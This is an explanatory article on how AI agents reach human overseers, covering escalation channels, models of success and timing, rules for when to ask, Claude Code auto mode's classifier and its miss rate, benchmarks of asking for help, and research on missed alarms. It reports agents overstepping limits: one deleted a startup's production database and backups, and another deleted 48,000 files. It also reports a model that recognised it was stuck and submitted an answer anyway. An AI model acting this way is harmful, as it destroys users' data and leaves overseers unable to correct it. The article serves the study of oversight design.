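# How AI agents can interrupt their human overseers, and what happens when they cannot

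## What has to happen for an agent to reach its overseer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and buying things. No person directs each step. The agent's overseer is the person entitled to approve, correct or stop its work, often the user who set the task. Agents now work for minutes or hours at a stretch while their overseers do something else, so human oversight depends partly on whether the agent can reach the overseer when a decision comes up.

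Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow web application, then goes into an hour-long meeting. Twenty minutes later, the agent's plan reaches a step that would delete a table from the production database, the live one that holds customers' records. The table looks unused, but it may hold the only copy of last year's invoices. The agent can't tell from the code, but the developer could in seconds. The situation calls for an escalation, which is a request from an agent, or from the software around it, for a person to decide or take over. Vendors also use the term; OpenAI (2026) markets Presence, a product for companies, with agents that "take approved actions, and escalate". An escalation needs a channel, which is any way for a request to reach a person, such as a terminal prompt, a chat message, an email, a push notification or a phone call. Here, the agent's only channel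 is a terminal window on a monitor two floors above the meeting room.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the whole production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, with a single API call (one instruction from one program to another). The call also wiped the backups held by the company's cloud provider, and a 30-hour outage followed.

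Definitions of oversight tend to assume that somebody is watching. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when the risks require it, and its real-time form involves continuous monitoring. The developer in the meeting isn't monitoring anything. Escalation moves part of the monitoring into software, which works as long as the software alerts the person at the right moments and the alerts get through. The paper calls the resulting transfer a handover, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Handover is still quite demanding, although the paper ranks it as the least demanding of the ways oversight can reduce harm, below catching the system's errors and below having the person and the system together outperform either alone.

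### Notifications, blocking requests and alarms

The messages an agent sends differ most in what happens if nobody reads them. A notification such as "Finished the first of three changes" needs no reply, and the work continues either way, so it is not an escalation. A blocking request holds an action until someone answers. For example, an agent that asks to delete a database table leaves it in place until the developer approves. An alarm reports harm that is under way or about to start, and that will not pause while the agent waits for a reply. If the table has already been deleted and customers cannot pay, an unread alarm means more lost sales, whereas an unread blocking request before the deletion would have stalled the agent.

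Whether a message is a notification or a blocking request depends on what the agent does after sending it, not on the wording. "About to delete the invoices table" is a notification if the agent then goes ahead, and a blocking request if it stops. An overseer who glances at the message on a phone during a meeting may not be able to tell whether it is safe to ignore.

### From the need to the effect

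For an escalation to do any good, seven things have to happen in order:

1. The agent, or a program that checks its actions, detects that a person should decide.
2. It sends a message.
3. The message arrives on a device or in an application that the overseer uses.
4. The overseer notices it.
5. The overseer takes in the situation: what the agent was doing, what it proposes, what could go wrong.
6. The overseer decides.
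7. The decision takes effect, because the agent or its surrounding software carries it out.

The first step need not depend on the agent's own judgement. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, that sent every pending action of a coding agent to a second, small model. The prototype approved the routine 90 per cent of actions automatically and routed anything sensitive to Slack, the workplace chat application, for a person to review. This design covers the first three steps, but the remaining steps depend on a person who may be asleep.

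A failure at the third, fourth, fifth or sixth step can look the same to the agent, because in each case it gets no answer. A delivery receipt shows only that the request arrived. To rule out a failure to notice the request, the system needs an acknowledgement, which is a deliberate sign from the person that they have seen it.

The fifth and seventh steps are easy to leave out of a design because it is easy to assume that a message has worked once someone has read it. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervention requires both. The overseer must understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. They also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An overseer who cannot receive requests is in that position, even with broad permissions on paper.

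### The chance that every step succeeds

A simple model treats the sequence as a chain. The chance of a successful intervention is the product of the chances of each step, given that the steps before it succeeded. With the seven steps folded into four, it looks like this:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{recognise}) \times P(\text{deliver} \mid \text{recognise}) \times P(\text{notice in time} \mid \text{deliver}) \times P(\text{decide correctly} \mid \text{notice in time})$$

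The vertical bar means "given", and each condition includes all the earlier steps. Deciding correctly here includes taking in the situation, and the model assumes that a correct decision always takes effect. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of the moments that need a person, delivers 98 per cent of the resulting messages, and the overseer notices 70 per cent of those in time and decides 80 per cent of those correctly. The numbers are invented, and none of them looks alarming alone. Their product is about 0.49. Out of 1,000 moments when the agent needs a person, the losses fall as follows:

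| Step | Chance of success, given the steps before | Moments lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.90 | 100 |
| Delivery | 0.98 | 18 |
| Noticing in time | 0.70 | 265 |
| Correct decision | 0.80 | 123 |
| Successful interventions | | 494 |

The overall chance cannot exceed that of the least likely step, which is 0.70 with these figures, however much the other steps improve. An engineering team may well prefer to work on delivery because it can measure and control that step, but perfect delivery would raise the total only from 0.49 to 0.50. Getting the overseer to notice 90 per cent of requests in time would raise it to about 0.64.

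If every request blocks the agent until the overseer answers, the 283 moments lost at delivery and noticing become delays, and the table stays intact. Blocking does not help in the 100 moments when the software never recognised a need and so sent no request, or in the 123 when the overseer gave the wrong answer.

Each probability in the formula holds only under certain conditions, and a figure measured under other conditions can give the wrong result. Suppose the developer notices 80 per cent of requests in time when at a desk and 30 per cent when in meetings, and spends a fifth of the working day in meetings. The average over the day is 70 per cent. But if half of the agent's requests come during meetings, perhaps because the developer starts long tasks just before going into one, the formula should use 55 per cent, and the overall chance drops to about 0.39. The model also counts only the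 moments that needed a person. Needless requests affect the result indirectly, through alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many alerts that require no action.

### The time window

The second model concerns time. The time window runs from the moment the agent needs help to the moment when an answer would come too late. The delays of all the steps must add up to less than that:

$$t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{arrive}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{take effect}} < T_{\text{window}}$$

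In the developer's case, the software takes a few seconds to recognise the problem and deliver a message. The developer sees it 40 minutes later, when the meeting ends, then spends four minutes reading what the agent has done and one minute deciding, so the answer takes about 45 minutes. If nothing else is going on, the delay does no harm beyond the lost time. But if the agent asked to delete the table because the database server's disk will be full in half an hour, the answer arrives a quarter of an hour after the application has stopped working. A blocking request pauses only the agent's action. A better summary that cut the reading time from four minutes to one would not prevent the failure, because nearly all of the delay comes before the developer sees the message.

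Once a destructive action has begun, a person may have far too little time to stop it. At PocketOS, an overseer would have had nine seconds to see a message, understand it, decide and stop the deletion, so only a request sent before the call could have helped. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports a slower accident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the deletions ran at a steady rate, a person who hit stop after 30 seconds, which is fast for someone busy with other work, would have saved most of the files but still lost about 14,000.

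An overseer's average response time can fit within the available window even when some responses arrive too late. Suppose an overseer answers within two minutes four times out of five and after an hour the fifth time. The mean is under 14 minutes, but with a 15-minute window, one request in five misses it by 45 minutes. The relevant measure is the share of responses that arrive within the window. This measure also connects the two models, because the 0.70 for noticing "in time" already depends on how long the window is. The same overseer with the same habits would have a different figure for a two-minute problem than for a two-day one.

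### Why the problem has grown

When an agent needs approval for every command, its user has little choice but to stay near the screen. This arrangement is disappearing. By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a model called a classifier checks whether each action is potentially harmful, so the user no longer approves actions one by one. Vorwerck writes that the agent therefore works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, the classifier also caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they reviewed the prompts by hand, so fewer requests need not mean worse protection. But the longer gaps give the user more time to leave the screen before a request comes.

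Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. If it had asked a question at 1 a.m., it would probably have waited hours for an answer. The tasks his team picks for overnight runs suit this delay because they have a clear numerical measure of success, so the agent can tell whether it is making progress without asking. For riskier work, the engineers in Vorwerck's account go back to supervising the agent directly. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. This is a sensible way to keep the delay in noticing close to zero, but it gives up most of the benefit of a long-running agent.

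People also run several agents at once. Zhou usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. If each of four agents required one five-minute decision an hour, the decisions would take up a third of their overseer's time, and a request that arrived while the overseer was handling another would use up part of its window waiting. The overseer would also lose time to resumption lag, the time a person needs to get back into whatever the request interrupted.

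An always-on agent's work depends even less on the user's attention. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on 29 September 2026, and *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working when the user closes the chat. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and its user can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). When it does unprompted research in the background, it uses read-only tools, which can look things up but not change anything. Users can set Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and users must do sensitive jobs such as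 changing a password themselves.

Dots also start conversations. In one of the launch demonstrations that Keverenge describes, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two deliveries with prices. When the user picks one, the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it. This is a blocking request that the user has perhaps an hour to answer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, gives another example, in which a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". The user may have days to answer this request, but was not thinking about televisions and has to understand the situation from scratch. The same announcement extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default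 for Enterprise customers, who had them off by default at launch.

Early use revealed problems at two of the seven steps. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found the first permission requests well paced and not annoying. But each user had only one dot, with a single long conversation thread that search did not cover, so a request missed in the morning could be buried under hours of other messages by the afternoon. Voorhees also had to be on each of his other computers to give the dot permission to use it. When he was away from home, he had to connect to the computer remotely first. A bad Wi-Fi connection sometimes prevented this, so he could notice a request, understand it and decide to approve it, but still be unable to do so.

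## When an agent should interrupt

An agent has to choose when to ask, because asking about every step makes more work for its overseer than it saves, and never asking eventually leads to mistakes such as deleting the wrong database table. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes a way to make this choice. The paper's example, LookOut, was a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then filled in an appointment, asked the user first, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

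### The expected-cost rule

For an agent about to do something risky, the same reasoning gives a simple rule. The agent should ask before it goes ahead when

$$p \times L \times r > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action does harm, $L$ is the size of the harm, $r$ is the chance that asking leads the person to prevent it, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption. Suppose an action has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and the overseer would catch 60 per cent of such mistakes. Asking then saves 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $60 on average. If the interruption costs $15, or ten minutes of someone paid $90 an hour, the agent should ask. With a 0.1 per cent chance of the same loss, asking saves only $3 and the agent should carry on. The break-even point is a 0.5 per cent chance of harm.

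The value of $r$ depends on the remaining steps between the request and its effect. If the agent sends a notification and carries on, the notification must be delivered, and the overseer must notice it and decide what to do. For a developer in a meeting, $r$ might be 10 per cent, so a warning about the 2 per cent risk would be worth only $10, less than it costs, even though the action is as dangerous as before. A blocking request raises $r$ but adds the cost of waiting.

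The rule compares asking with going ahead, and an agent can often do neither. Say that deleting the unused table is worth $60 if it is safe, that the overseer always approves a safe deletion, and that the other figures stay the same. The three options then have these expected values:

| Chance of harm | Delete without asking | Ask first | Leave the table alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $55 | $43 | $0 |
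| 2% | −$41 | $4 | $0 |
| 5% | −$193 | −$58 | $0 |

If the overseer approves 40 per cent of harmful requests, asking is the best option only when the chance of harm is between 0.5 and about 2.2 per cent. Above that, the overseer is too unreliable to justify the risk for a $60 benefit, and the agent should drop the idea. With an overseer who catches 95 per cent of harmful requests, asking is best from about 0.3 to 14.5 per cent, so a more reliable overseer makes many more questions worth asking.

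In Horvitz's account, the thresholds also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, so the program should require stronger evidence that the user wants help before it steps in. Designers or users can also set the thresholds directly instead of estimating utilities, and LookOut supported both methods.

A language model can estimate some of these quantities during a task. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned probabilities to the things a user might want, simulated the possible answers to each candidate question, and estimated how much each answer would improve the final action. The agent asked a question only if the expected improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. The main alternative was to keep asking until the agent reached a confidence threshold,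 such as 90 per cent. A single threshold works poorly when the stakes vary. In these experiments, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10, so it made sense to ask more questions before a diagnosis. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the experimenters set the penalty for asking and the value of success in advance, and a deployed agent would have to estimate both.

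### When it pays to wait

An agent can also wait and ask later. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) counts only the benefit of seeing an email now rather than when the user would next have checked. If a delay costs $1 a minute, an alert is worth $10 to someone who will check in ten minutes and $40 to someone who will check in forty. If an interruption costs $15, the software should wait in the first case and interrupt in the second.

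The same paper also considers bundling several questions into one message. If an interruption costs the reader $15, a question worth $7 does not justify one by itself. Three such questions are worth $21 together, so a message containing all three is worth sending if it costs the reader less than that. Adding their values can overstate the total, because the answer to one question may settle another.

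Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, analysed a policy of waiting until the user is free, up to a limit $t$. Let $f(t)$ be the cost of a delay of length $t$, and $g(t)$ the chance that the user is still busy after that time. The expected cost of choosing the limit $t$ is

$$W(t) = [c + f(t)]\,g(t) + \int_0^t f(s)\,[-g'(s)]\,ds$$

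The first term covers the case where the user is still busy at the limit and suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers the case where the user becomes free earlier, at some time $s$, and suffers only the delay. If a busy user has a constant chance $\lambda$ per minute of becoming free, waiting a moment longer is worthwhile as long as the harm from delay is less than $\lambda c$ per minute.

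Achloptas and Horvitz recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 people at work, and the average spell lasted 43 seconds. If spells are that short and an interruption costs $15, waiting until the user is free is worthwhile unless delay costs more than about $21 a minute. But these people were active at their desks. For someone whose busy spells average 40 minutes, the break-even cost of delay is about 38 cents a minute. Sometimes delay does little harm at first and then suddenly a lot, as when a server's disk is about to fill up. In that case, the best time limit on waiting may fall just before the harm rises steeply, even if the user is still busy. Before that limit, the software can look for a breakpoint, a moment between two units of work.

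### What triggers a request

A request usually starts when the agent reports that it is unsure, a fixed rule matches the type of action, or a separate classifier flags the action.

An agent's own report can catch problems that no rule anticipates, such as two requirements that contradict each other. But it is useful only if the agent's risk estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 2 per cent of the actions it rates as 2 per cent risky turn out to be harmful. If the agent rates those actions as 0.1 per cent risky, it will value asking at $3 rather than $60 and stay silent. An underconfident agent overestimates the risk and spends $15 of its overseer's attention to save an expected $3. Calibration is hard to check at such low risks, because 10,000 actions with a 0.1 per cent risk produce only about ten harmful ones.

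*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a model that keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed and hands over to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected utility. The paper proves a calibration-dependent limit on how far this method can fall short of the best policy. In its simulations, the method fails when calibration is poor. The paper does not settle whether the signals from current language models are calibrated well enough.

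Even when a report of trouble is correct, a person doesn't always need to intervene. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working with web services and found that they sometimes recover from errors by continuing. It recommends intervening first in errors that the agent is unlikely to fix. In the expected-cost rule, $p$ should therefore be the chance of harm that the agent won't repair by itself.

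Fixed rules require approval for actions that are irreversible, affect people or systems outside the project, or cost more than a set amount. They work no matter how confident the agent is, and the overseer can know in advance what they cover. But the type of action is only a rough guide to its risk. The same command may delete a temporary file or last year's invoices. If the agent is allowed to run scripts, a rule that matches commands can also miss a deletion inside a script the agent wrote. And no rule about destructive actions will stop an agent from spending three hours on a harmless feature the user did not want.

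A separate classifier can consider context without relying on the agent's confidence, but it can miss dangerous actions or flag safe ones, especially if it lacks information. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared when people and language models stepped in while monitoring a student's reasoning. The models intervened in 94 per cent of cases, on average about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened in 74 per cent, about three quarters of the way through. When given the full context, the models became more selective and waited longer. Tutoring differs greatly from software deployment, but the result is a reason to test when a monitoring model intervenes as well as what it detects.

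The event a classifier looks for also affects how much work the person has to do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. When software called in a worker because a question was beyond the AI agent's abilities, chats took 19.1 per cent longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start, with no detectable loss of quality. When the trigger was the customer's frustration or scepticism, chats took 40.8 per cent longer. Frustration is a late trigger because something has usually gone wrong by the time a customer shows it.

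### How auto mode decides what reaches a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers that combine fixed rules with a classifier. The first tier allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's settings specifically allow. The second allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. The third sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any shell command, because they would let the riskiest actions bypass the classifier.

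The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. It also doesn't see the results of those actions, because they might contain hostile instructions. Its default rules block mass deletion of cloud storage, deployments to production and more than a dozen other kinds of action, unless the user has authorised them. A vague request doesn't count as authorisation. If a user says "clean up old branches", the classifier should block the deletion of branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

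When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task instead of asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a permission prompt, so the user goes back to approving actions by hand. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, it can't ask anyone, so it ends the process.

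In the earlier example, the developer asked for a faster application and never mentioned deleting data. Auto mode would probably block the deletion, and the agent would carry on without deleting the data or asking the developer. That is fine if the deletion was optional. If the task depended on it, the agent could choose to ask, or it might keep trying until the third block brought the developer in.

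The limits of three and twenty look reasonable because the classifier seldom blocks safe actions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, it blocked 0.4 per cent of the safe ones. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 safe actions in a session to reach twenty mistaken blocks. The chance of three mistaken blocks in a row would be about one in 16 million if they were independent. They are not, because an agent may retry something similar, but three blocks in a row usually mean that the agent's plan conflicts with a boundary, which a person can resolve.

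Missed actions are the more serious problem, because the person never hears about them. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. The tested classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better.

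### How often agents and users interrupt in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. The data cover late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. The study measures turns, which last from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

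The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. Among Anthropic staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually and interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to around 9 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes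 wrong. This is plausible, but stepping in works only while the user is watching. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their rate rose more slowly, and Claude stopped to ask more often than they stopped it. The reasons differed:

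| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was overdoing the task | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
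| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of Claude's stops was for approval. Many of the others concerned what the user wanted or information that Claude lacked, and a bad guess about these would probably waste work. In the largest group of user interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, some of which Claude could perhaps have asked for. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so the rising number of questions is only weak evidence that it asks for help when it needs it.

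Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of the actions that agents built by other companies took on the simplest tasks, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible. Requiring approval for each of those would interrupt about once in 125 actions, which may be practical even for a long task. Claude classified the actions, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

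### Benchmarks of asking for help

To test whether agents ask at the right moments, researchers need tasks with known gaps. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries in the language SQL. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick". An agent can't find or guess the missing facts, but it can ask a simulated human, which answers only questions about a real gap.

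The benchmark scores questions by precision, the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that covers 80 per cent of the gaps by asking fifty questions, with a precision of 8 per cent, scores only 14.5 per cent. The benchmark also records how often an agent completes a task in at least one of three attempts. The spring 2026 models did well when they had all the information from the start and badly when they had to ask for it:

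| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

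The completion rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass, but no model asked about even 40 per cent of the gaps in the software tasks. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed but did not act on it. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A trigger that relies on the agent's own report works only if the agent both recognises the problem and asks.

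Asking every question before the overseer leaves for a meeting would not solve the problem. In the SQL tasks, most of the gaps became visible only once work had begun. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description without access to the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent.

Training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps found. Precision and recall both improved on new tasks, and training on SQL tasks also helped with software tasks. Newer models also score far higher than older ones. In the current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, GPT-5.4 scores 9.67 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33, while GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32,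 Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33 and Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67. The ranking doesn't label its measure, and some older models' scores differ from those in the paper, so it is safest to compare scores only within the ranking.

HiL-Bench's simulated human answers immediately, and every question counts the same. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much of the user's attention each question takes. Every question takes one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. In 75 per cent of their judgements that were not ties, they found the conversation with the higher estimate more tiring.

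The experiment gave eight models customer-service tasks with simulated users and limited how many questions the models could ask. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73, 52 and 36 per cent, and preserved 49, 71 and 80 per cent of the extra reward that came from asking. The models kept between 86 and 94 per cent of the total task reward they earned with unlimited questions, a higher share because they earned much of that reward without asking anything. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16 per cent.

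The models differed greatly in how much they gained from asking. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the demand on the user's attention by a further 13 per cent, with little loss of reward. Without that record, the same check removed useful and useless questions alike.

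Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method, which did not reduce the demand on users' attention. The adaptation weighed how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, whereas the original calculated how much the answer would improve the outcome. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the original method, but it is a reason for caution about choosing questions by how much they reveal instead of how much their answers would help.

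A fixed limit on questions has a similar weakness because it ignores the stakes. An agent that has used all three of its questions on shirt sizes can't ask about a $5,000 risk. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that the service's policy requires from their limit, and a limit for coding agents would need a similar exemption for confirming destructive actions.

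## Whether the overseer notices the signal

A request that arrives on an overseer's phone or laptop competes for attention with whatever the overseer is doing. Whether the overseer notices it depends partly on its salience, meaning how strongly it stands out from its surroundings. It also depends on the overseer's habits and what they expect to find, since both affect where people direct their attention.

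### What draws attention

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model to predict where people look when they have several things to monitor, as pilots and drivers do. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and a common form is

$$P(A) = s\,S - ef\,EF + ex\,EX + v\,V$$

Here $P(A)$ is the chance that a person attends to an area $A$, such as a cockpit instrument or a window on a screen. The lower-case letters are weights that set how much each of these properties counts:

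- Salience ($S$) comes from physical features such as brightness, size, movement and loudness.
- Effort ($EF$) is the work of moving attention to the area, from a glance sideways to getting up and finding a phone. It makes attention less likely, hence the minus sign.
- Expectancy ($EX$) is how often the person expects new information to appear there.
- Value ($V$) is how much that information matters to what the person is trying to do.

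The result is a score rather than a true probability, and comparing the scores of competing areas gives each one's share of attention.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example is now at a desk, working on a spreadsheet, with a phone beside the keyboard. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 3, and all the weights are set to 1.

| Signal | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
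|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge on a background browser tab | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chat message with a pop-up banner | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Ringing phone | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The badge is tiny, and the developer has to leave the spreadsheet to find out what it means. Chat messages arrive all day, so the developer checks them often, although most are unimportant. Calls are rare, and people usually have a reason to call.

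The table doesn't account for the importance of the particular request. The developer hasn't read the message yet, so its value can only reflect what that channel usually carries. The badge still scores 1 even if the agent is asking to delete last year's invoices. The software can raise the score by making an important request more salient or by sending it through a channel that the developer already takes seriously.

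Fournier, a researcher whose team studied how notifications distract people, told PsyPost that the disruption lasts about seven seconds. It reflects learned associations and possible social relevance, Fournier said, as well as how much the notification stands out. An agent that rarely asks for anything is at a disadvantage because its overseer has little reason to expect a request or check for one.

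SEEV predicts pilots' attention well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues tested an extended version in a realistic simulator of a Boeing 747 cockpit, where its predictions correlated at 0.85 with how the pilots distributed their attention, accounting for about 72 per cent of the variation. In a simpler simulator, the model predicted differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes in the aircraft's mode indicators, with correlations above 0.95 across conditions. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built SEEV into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates human operators. Pilots scan a fixed set of instruments, and researchers can work out how often each one changes and how much it matters. These quantities are much harder to estimate for someone doing office work, so SEEV is more useful to designers of agents as a checklist than as a source of exact predictions.

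### Missing a signal in plain sight or hearing

People can look straight at something and fail to see it because their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

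Pilots also miss unexpected events. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used 25 studies of how often this happens to test a version of the SEEV model designed to predict it. They attribute many aircraft accidents partly to pilots not noticing inconspicuous events outside the centre of their vision. An overseer who is reading something else could miss a badge in the corner of the screen for the same reason.

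People can also miss a sound when they are concentrating on something else, even though they can't close their ears. This is called inattentional deafness. *The dual system model of distraction* describes an experiment in which people without musical training counted drum beats in a piece of orchestral music. Near the end, an electric guitar played a 20-second solo. Only one of the people counting beats noticed it, compared with more than half of those who simply listened.

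A demanding visual task can also make people miss a sound. Macdonald and Lavie had people make easy or difficult visual judgements and played a brief, unexpected tone. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, 21 of 28 people reported the tone during the easy task, and only seven did during the difficult one. Murphy and colleagues found no such effect in four experiments where the main task also used hearing, so the result may not apply to every kind of task.

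In Macdonald and Lavie's experiment, the tone was a surprise. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, removed most of the surprise by asking people to listen for a tone that came on half of the trials. People still detected it less well during a harder visual search, even when they reported the tone before giving their search answer, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Knowing that a signal may come helps, but people absorbed in another task can still miss it.

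Researchers disagree about which kind of difficulty makes people miss signals. Lavie's experiments varied perceptual load, the amount of detail a person has to take in. But in a simulated air traffic control task, *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* found that people missed sounds because of cognitive load, such as calculating an aircraft's heading mentally. Their pupils were also smaller just before the sounds they missed, which probably indicates a momentary lapse in attention. An overseer tracking down a software bug often has both a crowded screen and a hard problem to think about, and it is unclear whether the crowded screen alone would be enough to make them miss an alert.

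Frédéric Dehais and colleagues tested a more realistic alarm in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014). They had 28 pilots make two landings each in a flight simulator, one of them in windshear, a sudden change in wind that can make an aircraft lose height. An alarm sounded during both landings. Every pilot noticed it in the landing without windshear, but 11 of the 28 (39 per cent) failed to report it or react properly in windshear. With so few pilots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 58 per cent.

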